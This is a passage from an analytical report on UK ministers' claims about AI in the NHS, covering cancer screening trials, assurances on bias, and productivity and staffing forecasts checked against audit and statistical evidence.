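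He was less careful about prostate cancer. In a written answer to the Bishop of St Albans on 19 April 2024, he said the government had "made significant strides" in enabling the use of AI to diagnose many cancers, including prostate. As evidence, he said that three of the 86 award projects concerned the disease, according to the text reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about possible surge in cases* (2024). One was Paige, which helps pathologists find and grade cancer in biopsy samples. He did not say how accurate it was or how many hospitals used it. He also gave the lower total of £113 million for the award, without mentioning the change.

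Two years later the government was more cautious, at least about screening. A health minister told the Lords on 18 June 2026 that AI in screening was "still in a trial phase" and that the new prostate screening programme would not use it at first, according to Westminster Brief's *Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026). The NHS would pilot AI for reading prostate MRI scans. The minister's statement does not contradict what Lord Markham wrote about Paige, because pathologists use Paige later, after a biopsy.

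### Breast screening

The best evidence for AI in screening comes from breast X-rays, or mammograms, but Lord Markham's views on this subject are hard to trace. Lord Kamall, who answered for the department in the Lords before him, gave a fuller account on 3 March 2022. He explained that two radiologists review every NHS mammogram, the second without knowing the first one's opinion, and that the AI Award was funding a trial of AI as a replacement for the second reader (Parallel Parliament, *Breast Cancer*, 2022).

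Researchers in Sweden have since tested a related idea in a randomised trial of 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half of the women had the usual two readers. For the other half, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

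The trial's main measure was how many women were found to have cancer between screenings, since some of these are cancers the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of roughly 11 women. The result shows that the AI method was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it prevents such cancers.

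Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and AI reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do, according to the medical reference service epocrates. This evidence is far better than the evidence for the lung tools, but it does not settle the question Lord Kamall raised, because the Swedish radiologists still read the riskiest mammograms twice.

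The NHS is running its own trial, EDITH, with £11 million of government money and plans to include nearly 700,000 women. In a written answer of 23 March 2026, Baroness Merron said that an AI assistant "can perform a preliminary check" for a radiologist to verify, where previously two radiologists had to review each scan. She acknowledged in the same answer that the department had not yet completed a formal assessment, although a reader could take her description for normal practice (Parallel Parliament, *Breast Cancer*, 2026).

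### Assurances on safety and bias

Lord Markham made his main statement on safety in the second half of his written answer of 15 May 2023. He wrote that the department was "advancing regulation to ensure AI is safe, effective and addresses concerns about bias". It had paid the Health Foundation, a charity, to research how algorithms in health care affect different racial groups. It was also paying four public bodies to set up a joint service that would guide developers through the rules. They were NICE, the Health Research Authority, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices.

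These were real steps, and the answer on Parallel Parliament shows that the department took bias seriously enough to fund research on it. But helping developers understand the rules did not make the rules stricter. He did not say whether a company would have to show that its product worked equally well for different ethnic groups, or who would check its performance after a hospital installed it. His response to the 2024 independent review of equity in medical devices, which dealt with this kind of bias, is hard to find.

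Lord Markham gave his shortest assurance on 27 July 2023. A peer had asked how many automated systems the department used, "even partially", to make decisions affecting people's legal rights, and how many of them had published impact assessments. His whole reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2023), was that the department "does not use automated decision-making in line with" data protection law.

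The wording could mean that the department used such systems unlawfully, but he presumably meant that it had none that met the legal definition. However, the law's main restrictions were on decisions made solely by a machine, and the peer had also asked about partial use. A system that recommends a decision for an official to approve could therefore fall outside the answer. Any software in hospitals would also fall outside it, because the question covered only the department. He did not mention impact assessments.

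On 19 December 2023, Lord Markham told the Lords that "AI is only as good as the data that underlies it" and that England's 50 million GP and hospital records were "probably second to none around the world". He said the NHS was already using that data "to positive effect", for example with AI for cancer scans and strokes. Lord Turnberg, a Labour peer, pressed him to keep patient data available for medical research "in the rush to control" it, and Lord Markham agreed that it was a matter of balance (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

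The first half of his argument is sound, but a large set of records can still be inaccurate. When Ipsos analysed the lung screening pilot, they found almost 1,000 people whose CT scan was dated before their invitation. They excluded about 2% of records and had so few people from some ethnic groups that they could compare only "white" with "other than white". Testing whether an AI tool works less well for Black or South Asian patients would require finer data. It is also unclear whether the scan-reading tools he mentioned relied much on NHS records. The Edinburgh researchers say Veye Chest was developed using about 45,000 chest scans and radiologists' notes on them, which are different from the material in a GP's file.

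By 2026 peers were asking more pointed questions about bias. In the June debate on prostate cancer, one peer noted that developers often train MRI tools on groups with too few Black men, who have twice the usual risk of the disease. She asked whether the government would require independent tests on diverse populations before the NHS used such tools widely. The minister spoke about recruiting Black men to a screening trial, not about testing AI tools. When another peer asked for an assurance that AI tools would minimise bias and not widen health inequalities, the minister replied, "Yes, I can give that commitment."

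She did not say how the government would keep it. The MHRA has set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to review the current rules and recommend a new framework. Three years after Lord Markham told peers that the department was advancing regulation, the commission had not yet made its recommendations.

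## Forecasts of productivity and staffing

Lord Markham's largest hopes for AI concerned future care. He expected AI to help raise NHS productivity, which is the amount of care the service delivers for the staff, money and equipment it uses. He and other ministers thought the gains would come mainly from faster reading of scans, less paperwork for doctors and nurses, and fewer wasted appointments.

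Saving time on a task does not necessarily mean that more patients are treated. Suppose paperwork takes a fifth of a doctor's day and software halves it. The doctor gains a tenth of the day, enough to see at most 11% more patients. Achieving that increase requires the doctor to spend the saved time on patients and the hospital to have enough rooms, nurses and beds. Speeding up one step also achieves little if patients then wait just as long for the next, as they did in the LungIMPACT trial.

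### Who would run the scanners

On 26 June 2023, the King's Fund, a health think tank, reported that the UK had far fewer CT and MRI scanners than comparable countries. In that day's debate on lung screening, Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat, said the NHS also lacked people to operate the machines and assess the results. He worried that the new service would draw resources from existing ones.

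Lord Markham replied that the programme would need 184 radiographers and 75 radiologists, but that "the other big support will be the use of AI". According to Parallel Parliament, he said some "promising technology" would help "to a large degree". On the shortage of machines, he pointed to more than 100 community diagnostic centres, which had by then carried out about four million scans and other tests.

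He did not make clear whether the figures of 184 and 75 already included the effect of AI. If they did, he was counting that effect twice. Scan-reading software would in any case do little for most of these staff, because 71% of them were radiographers, whose main job is to operate the scanners.

The possible saving among the 75 radiologists depends heavily on which study a planner believes. If the radiologists only reported CT scans, the 14.6% cut in reporting time measured in Rotterdam would let 64 people do the work of 75. The 40% cut given in the Statement would reduce the number to 45.

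Baroness Merron, then in opposition, asked whether access to cancer treatment would improve along with screening, and whether the money was new. The NHS aimed to start treatment within 62 days of a GP's urgent referral for 85% of cancer patients, and had not met that target since 2015. Lord Markham said the programme would receive £1 billion of extra investment, rising to about £270 million a year, but he did not mention waits for treatment.

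When she asked again, Lord Markham apologised for answering "in a generic format" and said that people whose cancer is found early need less treatment. He added that the programme's resources "take into account the treatment required as well". His answer addressed the budget, but her concern was delay, which also depends on having enough surgeons, cancer specialists and operating time. He gave no forecast for any of those.

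### The Workforce Plan

Lord Markham told Lord Allan that the long-term workforce plan would cover much of this within days. NHS England's *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* (2023), published that week, forecast a shortage of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by 2036/37 unless the NHS trained more people, kept more of them and changed how they worked. The plan assumed that labour productivity would rise by 1.5% to 2% a year. NHS England called this "ambitious" and said it would require sustained investment in buildings and much more money for technology. If productivity grew more slowly, shortages could persist, and the NHS might have to hire more staff from abroad or more temporary workers.

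In the plan, NHS England predicted that AI and genomics would "transform our ability to prevent, diagnose, treat and manage disease" and promised an expert group to identify the most useful technologies. The plan was more specific about paperwork. HTN's health technology news report *Train, retain, reform* (2023) describes an example from general practice in which software could automate 44% of administrative work.

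The plan also uses 44% for a different measure. An evaluation at East Sussex Healthcare found that doctors spent 44% of their time on administration. The trust responded by employing doctor's assistants, so the reported fall in doctors' workload came from extra staff, not AI.

Peers questioned Lord Markham about the plan on 4 July (Parallel Parliament, *NHS Long-term Workforce Plan*, 2023). Baroness Merron said that neither the NHS nor any comparable health system had ever achieved productivity growth of 1.5% to 2% a year, and asked what the assumption was based on. Lord Allan accepted that good technology could raise productivity but warned that "technology poorly implemented can simply add to the frustrations of staff". He asked what the government was doing to find out how front-line staff experienced the systems they had to use.

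Lord Markham answered by describing a visit he had made the previous Friday to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London. Staff there had shown him databases for "basic patient tracking", which followed patients through their care. "They were using it and enjoying it, if that is the right word," he said. The example shows that staff can like a well-chosen system, but nothing in his description suggests that this one used AI. Lord Allan had asked about staff across the NHS, and one hospital's demonstration for a visiting minister is little evidence about them. Lord Markham did not explain the 1.5% to 2% figure to Baroness Merron.

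He cited Chelsea and Westminster Hospital as an example again the next day, when Lord Bethell asked about the pressure on doctors and nurses. He said doctors were frustrated at spending so much time "filling in paperwork and forms" and that the hospital was making changes so that they could be with patients (Parallel Parliament's record of *NHS: Doctors' Strikes* (2023)). He did not say how many hours the changes saved.

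In the Commons Statement on the NHS workforce plan, reproduced in Streetguide's *NHS Long-term Workforce Plan* (2023), ministers promised to revisit the plan every couple of years to reflect advances such as AI, so that the NHS could adjust the number of people it trained.

### What the model assumed

NHS England calculated how many staff it would need by assuming productivity growth of 1.5% a year up to 2024/25, none for the next two years, and 0.8% a year from 2027/28, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS England's modelling for the Long Term Workforce Plan* (2024). NHS England did not use the published range of 1.5% to 2% for this calculation.

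Over 15 years, the rates in the model add up to about 13% more work from each member of staff by 2036/37, compared with 25% to 35% more if growth were 1.5% to 2% every year.

NHS England told the auditors that the higher range included wider changes to services. Technology and buildings together were to contribute 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year, and better organisation of hospital care another 0.4 points. Treating patients in cheaper settings, creating new roles and adjusting to Covid-19 would add 0.2 points each. The breakdown gave no separate figure for AI, so nobody could later compare its contribution with a forecast.

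NHS England's conditions for the technology share included completing 40 new hospital schemes by 2030 and doubling NHS spending on digital services, but the government was already planning to finish only 32 schemes by then. NHS England's internal documents called the 1.5% to 2% figure "highly ambitious".

The lower figures were also demanding. Healthcare productivity had grown by about 0.7% a year on average before the pandemic, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), although that measure covers all inputs, not just staff. The auditors also doubted the model's assumption that thousands of newly qualified workers would do as much work as experienced ones.

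In *Ambitious goals in NHS workforce plan must match reality* (Nuffield Trust, 2024), Billy Palmer of the Trust, a health research charity, said the assumed gains were equivalent to around 200,000 staff by 2036/37 and had "always looked overly optimistic". Baroness Merron's question therefore concerned one of the plan's weakest points.

### Three debates on the future of the NHS

Lord Markham had the most time to explain his own view of AI in three long debates between June 2023 and April 2024. He spoke warmly of technology in all three, but his efficiency figures were not about AI.

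In the first, on 15 June 2023, he agreed with Baroness Merron about the promise of AI. "We know the scale of what it can do," he said. He added that the government was testing a category of "cancer-reading MRI AI-type devices", but gave no results.

The only AI figures he gave in that speech were again £123 million and 86 projects, which he credited this time to the AI Lab. Lord Allan had argued that the NHS had to improve quickly just to keep up as the population aged. Lord Markham agreed, and said the service would struggle to survive the century in its current form without innovation. He also returned to the difficulty of spreading new products. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the speech, he said a small company with a promising product got little more than "the telephone directory" and a wish of good luck. His remedy was to buy some technologies centrally.

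He then gave two figures, which he repeated in both later debates. He said the most "digitally mature" hospitals, meaning those with the best-developed computer systems, had 10% more output, and new hospitals that combined good systems with good buildings would be at least 20% more efficient. Neither figure measures the effect of AI, though a peer who heard them a few minutes after the passage on cancer scans might have thought they did.

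The 10% figure may reflect good management rather than the effect of computers. In November, Lord Markham told peers that he had tried to explain differences in hospital performance using local demographics, funding and other factors, but could account for only half the variation. He concluded that management and leadership explained the rest. If he was right, well-run hospitals may be better at both treating patients and installing computer systems, in which case giving a badly run hospital the same systems would not make it 10% more productive. The 20% figure was a forecast for hospitals that the government had mostly not yet built.

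Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the November debate marking the 75th anniversary of the NHS. He argued that the world was short of health workers and that the NHS needed "smart use of AI and technology" to free clinicians from clumsy computer systems. Baroness Merron said a Labour government would harness AI. Baroness Walmsley, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the workforce plan included AI and IT specialists as well as doctors and nurses. She also quoted an internal NHS England paper that described the organisation as "very good at generating ideas" for efficiency but lacking clear processes for evaluating them. According to the paper, there were probably so many initiatives that they overwhelmed the service.

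Lord Markham did not mention AI in his reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament (2023). He credited mobile scanners with finding most lung cancers at an early stage in the areas they visited, and said the 130 community diagnostic centres had carried out five million tests. His only figure on wasted appointments was a 10% cut in missed appointments among people who booked digitally, which he attributed to reminders on the NHS App. That cut is useful if the figure is correct, but reminders do not need AI, and people who book on an app may be more likely to turn up anyway.

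Lord Markham returned to AI in the third debate, on 18 April 2024. He wanted it to reduce administration so that doctors could concentrate on the work only they could do. He also said the NHS should use it to target screening at the people most likely to benefit, and he called data and AI "fundamental" to medicines tailored to individual patients. He gave no figures for any of these, according to Parallel Parliament. On productivity, he emphasised working computers, wifi and electronic patient records, which Baroness Merron had also said the NHS needed to modernise. This was probably the most realistic part of the speech, since AI tools can do little for a hospital with unreliable computers.

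His other figures were sometimes imprecise. He put the share of national income spent on health at 12% in June, 11% in November and about 10% in April. Part of the difference may come from what he was counting, since he spoke of "healthcare" in the first speech and "the NHS" in the last.

### £35 billion of savings or of output

The day after the March 2024 Budget, and before the April debate, Victoria Atkins, the Health Secretary, described a new £3.4 billion investment in NHS technology. She said in *The 2024 Budget and NHS productivity* (Atkins, 2024) that the investment and the workforce plan would raise productivity by 2% a year and unlock "£35 billion of savings by the end of this decade", about ten times the amount invested.

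She was more specific than Lord Markham about what AI would do, saying it could "potentially cut in half" the form filling done by doctors and nurses. She also said the government would upgrade more than 100 MRI scanners so that over 130,000 patients a year got faster results, or about 25 patients a week for each scanner, and that changes to the NHS App would prevent half a million missed appointments a year. She did not divide the £35 billion between these measures, and some of the others, such as electronic rostering, did not obviously involve AI.

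In April, Lord Markham corrected the description of the total, telling peers, "I am talking about increased output, not savings." A saving leaves the Treasury with money it can spend elsewhere, whereas extra output means more treatment from the same budget. His version is easier to reconcile with a growing waiting list, but it also sets a harder test, because halving form filling would count only if staff used the time to treat more people.

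Atkins said that Amanda Pritchard, the head of NHS England, had committed to the full 2%. Fifteen days later, the National Audit Office reported that the staffing model assumed no growth in 2025/26 or 2026/27. Lord Markham told peers they would be able to review a detailed productivity plan around July, when he left office.

### "As opposed to assuming that it is"

At the Health and Social Care Committee on 14 March 2023, the Conservative MP Dr Caroline Johnson had already asked Lord Markham how the government would know whether such savings were real. She asked how the NHS chose technology that made patients better over technology that merely looked "clever and whizzy". He talked about reminders for vaccinations and screening. She objected that she ignored her phone's nightly reminder to go to bed at 11.

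Lord Markham replied by pointing to the money spent on post, which he called "a very good cost saving straightaway". Johnson asked how he measured it as a saving "as opposed to assuming that it is". Markham answered that data could predict what groups of 50-year-olds were likely to die of, so that the NHS could offer them the right screening and treatment sooner. That may be a good use of data, but his answer did not address how he would measure a saving.

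She tried again with an example from Stanford, the Californian medical centre the committee had visited. Staff there had timed how long nurses spent answering calls to adjust blankets, blinds and room temperatures. Patients could now call a volunteer instead, and the hospital knew how much nursing time this saved.

Lord Markham did cite a measured result from Maidstone hospital in Kent, where a control room showed which beds were empty and called cleaners at once. He said this cut an hour from the time needed to prepare each bed and saved 130 bed days in a month. The arithmetic is plausible, since 130 days is 3,120 hours, or about 100 beds a day at an hour each. This was the best evidence he offered, although he did not describe the system as AI or say whether the hospital had treated more patients as a result.

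Dr Tim Ferris, NHS England's director of transformation, gave a fuller answer, defining value as patients' outcomes divided by costs and saying the NHS should measure both for everything it did. He said Maidstone had carried out a detailed economic analysis and that his team had "checked their homework" before considering a national programme. He added that such analysis was a standard part of the business case for national projects.

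His test was the right one, but a business case is mostly a forecast made before the money is spent. Johnson also needed to know whether anyone later checked the forecast. The internal paper that Baroness Walmsley quoted eight months later suggests that NHS England often had no clear way to do this.

Ferris had been less strict with his own AI examples earlier in the session. Cancer doctors had told him that software cut their radiotherapy planning time by 80%, which he called "an astounding increase in productivity". He did not say whether more patients got treatment. He also described skin clinics, including one in Birmingham, where a photographer took pictures of patients, AI read the pictures, and a dermatologist then reviewed them on a screen. This could let dermatologists handle two to three times as many patients. Much of that gain could come from the photographs alone, because the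 doctor no longer has to see each patient in person.

### Productivity and staffing since 2025

NHS productivity has recently grown faster than the workforce model assumed. *NHS Productivity & Finance* (2026), a dashboard run by the Shelford Group of large teaching hospitals, averages NHS England's monthly estimates. These averages show growth of 3.6% overall and 3.0% at acute and specialist trusts in 2025/26, a year for which the model had assumed no growth. The provisional figures for April to June 2026 are 1.9% and 1.2% respectively, although NHS England changed its method between the two periods. The government's target is 2% a year.

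NHS England's *NHS productivity growth estimate 2025/26 methodology* describes its productivity measure as experimental. While NHS England estimated growth, ONS figures showed a 1.5% fall in healthcare productivity in the second quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Management's *'We're turning a corner', Streeting hails NHS productivity growth*. The ONS advises against comparing its estimates directly with NHS England's because they measure different things.

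A hospital can become more productive without treating more patients. King's College Hospital, a London trust, recorded high productivity growth in early 2026 because it used 7.6% fewer resources to treat roughly the same number of patients.

The health department lists AI among the reasons for the recent growth in NHS productivity, alongside changes to planned operations, outpatient appointments and emergency care, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Patients treated more quickly as NHS productivity rises over year*. The article gives no separate figure for AI. Its clearest result is for a scheme that sent expert advisers to hospitals in 20 areas, where waiting lists fell by 87,000.

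An AI tool's effect on a trust's productivity would be difficult to detect. Researchers could compare trusts that adopted a tool early with similar trusts that did not, but productivity estimates cover everything a trust does. Radiology is a small part of that, so ordinary variation in the estimates could hide even a large improvement in reading scans. A study of a single department would be more likely to detect an effect if it counted the patients treated before and after the tool was adopted and compared the change with that in a comparison group.

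In its census for 2024, the Royal College of Radiologists reported a 29% shortage of radiologists in the UK and forecast that it would reach 39% by 2029 without further action. A staff census cannot show whether each radiologist now reads more scans, but the forecast gives no sign that AI would soon remove the need to train more radiologists.

The Labour government nevertheless expects the NHS to recruit fewer staff over the next decade than the 2023 plan forecast. The King's Fund calls this a valid political choice but says ministers must justify it with "realistic and evidence-based productivity assumptions". In January 2026 Karin Smyth, a health minister, told an MP that updated modelling would address the auditors' criticisms, according to Parallel Parliament. The new plan had not appeared by 19 May, when the Health Foundation published *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026).
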